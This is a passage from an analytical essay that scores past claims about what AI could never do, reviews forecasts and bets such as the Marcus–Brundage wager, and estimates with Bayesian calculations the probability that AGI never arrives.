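| Lucas, 1961, and Penrose, 1989 | Match the mathematical mind | In-principle | Untestable | – | – |
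| Dreyfus, 1965 | Play amateur chess | State report | Fallen | 2 | Yes |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Play top-level chess | In-principle | Fallen | 32 | No |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Play top-level Go | In-principle | Fallen | 51 | No |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Find hard proofs | In-principle | Fallen | 61 | No |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Translate, answer riddles, recognise distorted patterns | In-principle | Fallen | 58 | No |
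| Dreyfus, 1965 | Use common sense as reliably as a sensible adult | In-principle | Standing | – | Open |
| ALPAC committee, 1966 | Translate science usefully in the near future | Dated | Fallen | About 50 | Yes |
| Dreyfus, 1967 | Play table tennis | In-principle | Fallen | 57 | No |
| David Levy, 1968 | Beat him at chess by 1978 | Dated | Fallen | 21 | Yes |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Read handwriting | State report | Fallen | 49 | Yes |
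| Lighthill, 1972 | Learn in a highly general way before 2000 | Dated | Fallen | 48 | Yes |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Converse widely using SHRDLU's methods | Method | Fallen | About 50 | Yes |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Work as a general-purpose robot | In-principle | Standing | – | Open |
| David Levy, 1973 | Beat him at chess by 1988 | Dated | Fallen | 16 | Yes |
| David Levy, 1973 | Play like an International Master before 2000 | Dated | Fallen | 16 | No |
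| McCarthy, 1974 | Play master chess without recognising patterns | Method | Fallen | 15 | No |
| Dreyfus, 1979 | Answer any everyday question about a story using scripts | Method | Fallen | 44 | Yes |
| Searle, 1980 | Understand by running a program | Meaning | Untestable | – | – |
| Kasparov, late 1980s | Beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Dated | Fallen | Under 1 | No |
| Hut, 1997 | Beat the best at Go for perhaps a century | Dated | Fallen | 19 | No |
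| Fotland, 1997 | Play Go well by brute force | Method | Fallen | 19 | Yes |
| Kapor, 2002 | Pass a two-hour Turing test by 2029 | Dated | Standing | – | Open |
| Frank Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Drive by a set of written rules | Method | Fallen | 16 | Yes |
| Levesque, 2011 | Solve Winograd schemas from simple word statistics | Method | Fallen | 8 | Yes |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Add small numbers after learning only from text | Method | Fallen | Under 1 | No |
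| LeCun, 2022 | Learn from text that objects move with a table | Method | Fallen | 1 | No |
| Kambhampati, 2024 | Plan without a separate checker | Method | Fallen | 1 | No |
| Brooks, 2025 | Learn dexterity without data about touch | Method | Standing | – | Open |

| Kind of claim | Right | Wrong | Open | Untestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State report | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dated forecast | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
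| Method claim | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| In-principle claim | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Claim about meaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 14 | 14 | 4 | 3 |

In-principle claims did worst, but a machine can refute a claim of "never" and nothing can confirm one. A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 2*, a discussion of Dreyfus's 1965 report, raised the same objection. Machines have refuted seven of the nine testable in-principle claims and have not yet refuted the other two.

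The four dated forecasts about the near future (Bar-Hillel's, the ALPAC committee's and two of David Levy's) were all correct. The longer-range ones were less accurate. Kasparov's was proved wrong within a year, though Lighthill was right about the next 28 years.

Six claims about methods held, and four of those were about things people write by hand: features, scripts, driving rules and SHRDLU's procedures. Four claims about methods failed, including three about language models that failed within about a year. Critics have been much better at spotting the limits of methods that depend on human labour than the limits of methods that improve with more data and computing power.

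These counts come from a small sample of well-known claims, many of which aren't independent. Dreyfus made eight of the 35, and five of the seven failed in-principle claims are his and rest largely on the same argument. Someone who reads him as criticising only hand-written programs would count four of those five as correct claims about method, which would change the totals from 14 right and 14 wrong to 18 right and 10 wrong. The fifth, about chess, would still be wrong.

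Leaving out Descartes, the in-principle claims that have fallen took 54 years on average to do so. This average excludes the two still standing, which are already 61 and 53 years old. If both fell in 2050, the average would rise to about 60 years, and if either never falls, no average can be calculated for the full set. The lags of recent claims look short partly because a claim from 2020 that has already fallen can't have lasted more than six years.

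### How Armstrong and colleagues rated Dreyfus

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues studied five famous predictions about AI, after first looking at a collection of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and the dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of all the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made.

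"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" (2014) calls Dreyfus's 1965 report very prescient. Dreyfus had no background in AI, but he expected the optimism of the time to fade and gave good reasons, such as the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. According to the paper, his main mistake was pushing his predictions to extremes.

Armstrong and colleagues compared Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester proposed that ten people could make significant progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They were the best experts available and their plan was careful, so someone in 1965 would have had every reason to trust them over Dreyfus. The plan turned out to be badly wrong, and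 Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the researchers should have been less certain, and should at least have watched for the pattern of early success and later stalling that Dreyfus described.

This rating is somewhat generous to Dreyfus. It credits him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, although one beat him within about two years. It also reflects what machines could do in 2014, when the counterexamples to Dreyfus were chess, understandable translation and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Armstrong and colleagues could write that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. Machines now do several of those tasks well. A rating made today would still favour Dreyfus on how long the work would take, but would favour the Dartmouth group on whether digital computers could do it.

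One of their explanations for bad forecasts has held up well. They distinguished progress that needs only hard work, which people can schedule, from progress that needs new ideas, which they can't. Their example of the second kind was solving the Riemann hypothesis, because they saw no way to predict when that would happen. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner guest asking whether AI would need several more years to prove it. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

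### Scoring today's sceptics

The largest attempt since then to score a critic's claims concerns Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known sceptics of language models. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022, and used Claude and ChatGPT to compare them with the evidence available on 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and his specific, technical claims held up best.

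Including every claim avoids the bias of picking memorable ones. But language models did the grading. Specific technical complaints also often describe how current models behave, such as an error one has just made, so a high score on them doesn't show that Marcus is good at predicting what later models will do.

Other sceptics have done worse. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the record of a widely cited critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", and its revenue grew by 22 percent the next year. That forecast was about business rather than what machines can do, but it shows why it makes little sense to give all sceptics a single score.

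### When Simon's forecasts came true

The optimists' mistakes are easier to measure because they gave dates.

| Simon's forecast | Due | Came true | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 |
| Computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 29 or 59 |
| Computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Arguably the 1990s | About 30 |
| Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about them | 1967 | No | 59 so far |
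| Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | No | 41 so far |

The date for the theorem depends on whether the Robbins conjecture was important enough to count, though a proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly would. The music forecast has no clear date. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but Simon's test was the opinion of critics. The psychology forecast was partly right, since many psychologists did start to describe the mind as processing information, but most of their theories still aren't programs or statements about programs.

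Simon's prediction about chess came true thirty years late, and Dreyfus was wrong to doubt that it would come true at all. Both sides were also wrong about translation. Bar-Hillel thought machines would never translate well, and the researchers he visited thought they soon would. It took about 65 years. So one side being wrong about an ability is very weak evidence that the other side was right.

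Optimists, unlike critics, can move a failed prediction to a later date. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human "around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that this is nearly the same forecast with 2027 in place of 2025. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, found that most of the 2025 forecasts she graded had overestimated AI. She adds that people who publish striking short-term forecasts tend to expect a lot from AI.

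### Which claims people remember

People quote spectacularly wrong forecasts for decades but usually forget modestly right ones, which can make critics seem wrong more often than they were. Suppose critics make 100 claims and 20 turn out wrong. If people remember half of the wrong claims but only one in twenty of the right ones, they will remember ten wrong claims and four right ones. The critics will seem to have been wrong 71 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

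Collections of failed predictions make this worse, and people compile them about both sides. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists optimists' forecasts, including Simon's two and one from Minsky in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence in "three to eight years". As its name suggests, it leaves out forecasts that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes. By September, one of its five settled forecasts, a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. But it covers the most prominent predictions, and five is too few to support much of a conclusion.

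People also misremember what critics said, as they did with the ALPAC report. The selection of the 35 claims above is also biased, because most are included for being famous. The full record of sceptical statements probably contains more dull, correct ones.

### When the test moves

People often respond to a machine's success by deciding that the task never required intelligence. This is called the *AI effect*, and researchers have complained about it since the 1960s. Papert noticed in 1968, "sometimes with great amazement", how easily discussions shifted from whether a mechanical chess champion was feasible to whether it would have an inner life like a person's.

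The charge of evasion is strongest when a critic drops a claim about performance without admitting it. A critic who says that no computer will play good chess, and after losing to one says that chess was only calculation, has replaced a failed prediction with a claim that can't be disproved. If any task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, no evidence could ever count in favour of machine intelligence.

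In his request for milestones, as quoted by Dreyfus, Paul Armer called these tasks "incontestably 'thinking'" because only humans could do them. By that standard, a task stops counting as thinking once a machine can do it.

In the other case, the test was only ever a stand-in for broader intelligence. People cared about chess because everyone who played it well could also do many other things that take intelligence, and it was reasonable to expect the same of a machine. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess well without those other abilities, so someone who then loses interest in chess isn't necessarily dodging the result.

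In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, that by 2030 no AI would write number theory papers on its own at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won. He conceded in the summer of 2026 and paid. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explains that no such paper had appeared yet, but new results had convinced him that one would very soon. He also says the test was flawed, because he had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which was "definitely not true".

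Marcus's examples are harder to judge. In 2020 he gave GPT-2 sentences to finish, and it completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". According to *My Bet*, he concluded that the whole approach of learning from massive data had so far failed. Later models stopped making such mistakes, and he found new ones, such as GPT-4o leaving several states out of a table of all the US states. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that o1, which was already on sale, listed all fifty.

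Marcus can say that each example only illustrated a general unreliability, and that the unreliability remains. This is fair as long as new mistakes are about as easy to find as before. If they become harder and harder to find, the general claim is getting weaker too, even though it has never clearly failed. The best way to avoid this ambiguity is to agree on the test before anyone knows the result.

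### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they bet on. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and they left out physical tasks.

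The rules allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems. A panel acceptable to both sides decides whether a task is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it.

The panel won't rule until the period ends, so the statuses below are estimates. On software, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large programming tasks when the results are easy to check. On games, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80 percent chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training.

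| Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh in the right places, and summarise it accurately without spoilers | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably done; Taylor thought it perhaps passed by the end of 2025 |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Unclear; the hard part is never inventing anything |
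| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Probably not; leading models scored below 1 percent on unfamiliar games in March |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Unclear; a model can look up each case, so the question is reliability |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partly; the size is no longer a problem, but "bug-free" is a strict standard |
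| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | No sign of it |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No sign of it |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Arguable |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably close |

The judges will have the most trouble with scientific discovery. AI has now solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but the judges must decide whether a proof is a scientific discovery, whether it shifts a paradigm, and how much human help is too much. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the results OpenAI released in October, but did not doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them.

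The last task has the clearest test. The AI has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields into formal proofs. After Litt raised concerns about the setup, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics. The Riemann proof shows that models can write millions of lines of Lean, but that isn't quite the same as faithfully translating someone else's argument.

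In early 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). In September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". That looks too low, because AI seems able to do at least the novel-reading task, and he wrote it before the Riemann proof. Marcus is still more likely to win, because Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks. If AI fails at the books and the screenplays, it has to do all the others, several of which allow no mistakes. A win would show that Marcus was right about what AI could do by the end of 2027, which is all the bet covers.

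## The probability that AGI never arrives

If Marcus wins his bet, AI will have failed to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. That would not come close to showing that AGI will never arrive, because that claim covers every future year. The claim could be true in three different ways.

AGI might be *impossible in principle*, meaning that no program on any computer could do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. It might be *possible but never achieved*, because it costs too much or nobody finds out how. A complete solution of chess is probably like this, since the game is finite but has far too many positions for any computer that people expect to build. Or something might *prevent* people from building AGI, such as a ban or a catastrophe that ends research. A ban would have to be worldwide and permanent, or it would only delay AGI.

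The record of refuted claims about what AI could never do is mainly evidence about whether AGI is impossible in principle, because each refuted claim of impossibility in principle rested on a reason that proved inadequate. It also says a little about whether people will manage to build AGI if it is possible, since it shows how long such advances can take. It barely helps estimate the chance that a nuclear war or a permanent ban will prevent AGI.

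Three simple calculations show how much the record should change someone's mind. Their inputs are illustrations, not measurements.

### Seventy years without AGI

AI researchers have worked towards general intelligence since about 1956 without reaching it, and this is some evidence that they never will. Let *p* be the probability someone gave to "never" at the start. Let *S* be the chance that AGI would still not have arrived by now, supposing it will arrive eventually. If AGI never arrives, its absence so far is certain, so Bayes' rule gives

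P(never | not yet) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*S*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *S* = 0.5, the probability that AGI never arrives is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 0.18. Seventy years without AGI would nearly double the initial probability but leave it well below one half.

The result depends heavily on *S*, which is hard to choose. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone isolated since 1956 who heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He looked at how often ambitious research fields reach their goals and settled on a central estimate of 1 in 300 for the chance of success in the first year. In the simplest version of his model, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in (300 + *n*) after *n* years of failure. The chance of getting through 70 years without AGI is then 299/369, or 0.81, and a starting probability of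 10 percent that AGI never arrives rises only to 12 percent.

People who expected AGI soon should revise their views more when it doesn't arrive. Davidson tried starting with a 20 percent probability that AGI is impossible. By 2020, this had grown to 23 percent for someone who initially gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving each year, but to 67 percent for someone who initially gave it a 1 in 10 chance. He found 67 percent implausible and took it as a reason to reject such a high starting chance. That seems right, because when a confident forecast fails, the most likely explanation is usually that the forecaster was too confident about the date.

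### What the fallen barriers add

Davidson's isolated person never hears about Deep Blue or the Riemann hypothesis. To include such news, it is easiest to work with odds. A 20 percent probability of never is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each time a barrier falls, the odds are multiplied by

P(fall | never) / P(fall | not never).

Suppose a typical barrier had a 60 percent chance of falling by now if AGI is impossible, and a 75 percent chance if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 0.8, which is fairly close to 1 because a computer could become chess champion even if AGI is impossible. Five independent falls lower the odds that AGI is impossible from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8⁵ = 0.082, a probability of 0.076. But if one cause brought down all five barriers, they count as one fall, and the probability is 0.167.

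The claims clearly did not fail independently. Neural networks trained on a great deal of data account for most of the failures, including those about translation, Go and everyday questions, and several of the failed claims rested on the same argument by Dreyfus. So 0.076 is too low. However, 0.167 is probably too high, because it doesn't account for one method working on so many unrelated tasks, which is more likely if computers can reach general intelligence than if they can't. Assuming a 40 percent chance of finding such a method if AGI never arrives and an 80 percent chance if it does, the ratio is 0.5 and the probability that it never arrives is 0.11.

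The barriers that haven't fallen are evidence too. On the same figures, a barrier had a 40 percent chance of still standing if AGI is impossible and a 25 percent chance if it is possible, a ratio of 1.6. One standing barrier would therefore roughly cancel out two fallen ones (0.8 × 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.02). This holds only for barriers that should have had a good chance of falling by now. If almost nobody expected a general-purpose household robot by 2026, even if AGI is possible, its absence is very weak evidence.

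### Eight out of eight

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose eight barriers have been put to the test and all eight have fallen. The chance that the next one falls is 9/10, and the chance that four more all fall is

9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 = 9/13,

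or about 69 percent. If those four were all that separated today's systems from AGI, this would leave 31 percent for never.

A barrier that still stands doesn't count as a failure here, because AI could still overcome it. Go remained a barrier for just over 50 years after Dreyfus's report before AI overcame it, so counting it as a failure in 2010 would have mistaken slow progress for impossibility. Adding two standing barriers as failures would cut the 69 percent to 36 percent.

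But leaving them out causes a worse problem. Nothing can confirm a claim of "never", so this count can't include a failure. It would still be eight out of eight even if some barriers were permanent. The 9/13 is therefore poor evidence about whether permanent barriers exist.

The rule's starting point is also arbitrary. Laplace assumed that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near the two ends, raises the 69 percent to 82 percent. Davidson objects that Laplace's assumption gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success. Applied to calendar years, it would have given researchers an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Of the three calculations, the one using Laplace's rule deserves the least weight.

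### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

All three calculations treat success at one task as relevant to success at everything. Dreyfus denied this in 1965. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the best-known anthology of early AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, climbing a tree would count as progress towards reaching the moon. He later called this mistake the *first-step fallacy* and credited the idea to Bar-Hillel.

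Feigenbaum and Feldman had also asked whether there was any reason to suppose that machines would never reach human intelligence. They answered "None whatever", because nobody had proved that an insurmountable hurdle existed. Dreyfus parodied their passage by rewriting it in the voice of a fifteenth-century alchemist who sees no reason to suppose that people will never find the philosopher's stone. The parody still applies, because refuting every argument that AGI is impossible would not show that anyone is going to build it.

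The comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon holds only if AI's methods stop working partway. A good climber can get to the top of the tree without learning anything about rockets. AI looked like this in 1965, when Samuel's checkers program was no help to anyone working on translation. It looks much less like this now, because the same kind of network, trained in much the same way, translates, holds conversations and finds proofs, and developers have usually improved all of these by extending the method. The method might still reach its limits in some areas. In 2025, language models had trouble retaining what they learned on the job, and in early 2026 they were very inefficient at learning unfamiliar games.

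Dreyfus's 1965 report compared AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon. Even if the comparison is right, it only shows that current methods won't lead to AGI, not that no method will. People reached the moon by rocket less than four years after the report. The comparison is a reason to distrust short forecasts, but it gives almost no support to the claim that AGI will never arrive.

### The argument from complex systems

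A proof that AGI is impossible would make these calculations pointless. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, believe they have one. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They conclude that people will not ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. In outline, the argument is:

1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
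2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one that, among other things, changes its own parts over time, depends on its surroundings and magnifies small differences. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Their answer to the objection that someone might discover new mathematics is that it would have to be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that there is no sign of one coming. The revised edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument.

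The second step is the easiest to doubt. AlphaGo did not emulate Lee Sedol's brain, and the models that translate and prove theorems don't emulate a translator's or a mathematician's. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes emulating someone, or following the same internal procedure, from simulating them, or getting the same results by any means. He thinks AGI needs only simulation. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject routes to AGI that don't emulate the brain, but the machines built so far suggest that they rejected them too quickly.

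The third step requires more than intelligence seems to need. Nobody can predict weeks ahead exactly where a hurricane will come ashore, but meteorologists can model hurricanes well enough to warn people and to generate a realistic storm that never happened. An AGI would be like that generated storm, because it would need to think roughly as well as people do without matching any one person thought for thought. Landgrebe and Smith also want driverless cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have it either.

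Rapaport argues that the fourth step shows at most that nobody can model the brain precisely with today's mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems don't fit any *known* type of model, but to justify "never" they would have to show that no other type could exist. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails here, because well-tested physical laws rule out perpetual motion machines and no such law rules out intelligent software. Rapaport adds that one of the textbooks Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic.

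Landgrebe and Smith's argument has a testable consequence. They hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and one section of their book is called "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". Since the book was published, models have passed five-minute Turing tests. Those tests don't require full mastery of language, so Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that the results don't refute them, but the results do count against the book.

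### A proof that learning is too hard

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), make a more precise claim. They say they have proved that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. This would not make AGI impossible in principle. It would put AGI in the same position as a complete solution of chess.

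In the proof, an engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program, below some fixed length, that behaves acceptably in new situations noticeably more often than random guessing would. The proof assumes that she has an efficient method for doing this and uses it to solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. That problem starts with a supply of data with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true. The engineer's method would settle it, because it would find a program that beats chance in the first case and would fail in the second. So if the problem has no efficient solution, the engineer's method can't exist.

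Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The problem it proves hard is learning from any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including the output of cryptographic functions designed to look random. Human behaviour is far more regular, since chess players make legal moves and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on cryptographic output, so the proof shows only that no method can learn everything.

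Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. Nothing in it depends on the data coming from people, so it would equally "prove" that machines can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A similar problem arises with language. Writing is human behaviour, and language models predict it far better than chance. (Strictly, this doesn't contradict a theorem about how difficulty grows with size, but it is hard to square with the claim that the theorem describes real people.)

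One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts that they can, because human working memory is so limited. People use pen and paper for long calculations, and if the written steps are in the training data, the learning problem may become much easier. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and an account of what particular networks can easily learn, and nobody has supplied either. Guerzhoy accepts that he hasn't proved AGI possible.

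Lucas and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem would also rule out AGI if it worked, but it has the gaps described earlier. That leaves no sound proof that AGI is impossible. There is also good reason to think it is possible in principle, because brains are physical systems that do everything on the list. Even Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics.

### What forecasters say

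Few forecasts include a probability that AGI will never arrive. Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10 percent probability that AGI is impossible, and his most pessimistic estimate starts with 20 percent. He says he chose these figures by intuition. He also gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2100, but most of the other 80 percent went to later dates rather than to AGI never arriving.

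In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 researchers when the chance of a machine that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Respondents could also answer "never" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Chance of arrival | Answered "never" | What this implies about the probability of never |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | Above 90% |
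| 50% | 4.1% | Above 50% |
| 90% | 16.5% | Above 10% |

About five in six therefore put the probability of "never" at 10 percent or less, and only about one in 25 thought it was the most likely outcome. They were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers exclude catastrophes. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked 80 fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive, and 25 percent chose "never". But superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI. Each person could also pick only one answer, so the 25 percent is a share of people, not a probability, and someone who gave "never" a 40 percent chance might have picked it.

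The largest survey can't measure the probability that AGI never arrives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. To combine the answers, the paper fitted each person's three estimates with a curve that always climbs to 100 percent in the end, so even a respondent who was sure that AGI would never arrive would have ended up with a date. The survey also told respondents to assume no major disruption. The answers depended heavily on wording. When the question was about all *occupations* instead of all tasks, the 50 percent date moved to 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The survey is now three years old and predates most of the progress on planning,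 puzzles and mathematics.

More recent surveys mostly don't ask whether AGI will ever arrive. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a 2025 survey of 475 people for the same AI association. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can agree with that and still expect a different method to produce AGI in ten years, though people often quote the result as pessimism about AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in 2025 whether progress by the end of 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, and "rapid" got 23 percent. None of the options was that AGI would never arrive. Short-term forecasts don't help estimate that probability either. If Elon Musk's 2027 date for AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level passes without it, that will mostly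 be evidence about how reliable his forecasts are.

Some people would put the probability that AGI never arrives at zero because they think it already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were general enough to count, despite their flaws. The economist Tyler Cowen said the same of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made the case in *Nature* in February 2026, partly on the grounds that no individual person is good at everything either. The disagreement is mainly about what "AGI" means. Davidson's much more demanding definition requires a program to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money.

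At the other extreme, some definitions of AGI set requirements that no performance could satisfy. If AGI must be conscious, or must understand in Searle's sense, a machine could do every intellectual task and it would still be unclear whether AGI had arrived. The probability that AGI never arrives would then depend on the philosophy of mind, and it wouldn't change however many supposed barriers machines overcame.

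### A defensible range

The table below combines the first two calculations for AGI defined by performance on intellectual tasks. It uses Davidson's 1 in 300 for the years that have passed without AGI, and treats all the barriers AI has overcome as one event with a ratio of 0.5.

| Probability of never at the start | After 70 years without AGI | After one method overcame many barriers |
|---|---|---|
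| 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 12% | 6% |
| 20% | 24% | 13% |

This gives a probability of about 3 to 13 percent that AGI is either impossible or possible but never achieved. Anyone who thinks the barriers are worth only a single ratio of 0.8 should get about 20 percent from the bottom row. The lower half of the range is easier to defend, though, because the calculation gives no extra weight to the proofs of 2026 and gives real weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible in principle, for which there is currently no good argument.

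The estimate assumes that people keep trying to build AGI. If research stopped for good in 2030, AGI might never arrive even if it had been only a few years away. The estimate also leaves out physical work, so someone whose definition of AGI includes a general-purpose robot should put the probability somewhat higher.

The probability that catastrophe or deliberate prevention stops AGI can't be estimated from the critics' record and has to be added separately. Putting it between 2 and 10 percent would raise the total to roughly 5 to 20 percent. At the top of that range, nearly half of the probability that AGI never arrives would come from human-caused catastrophe or a decision not to build it.
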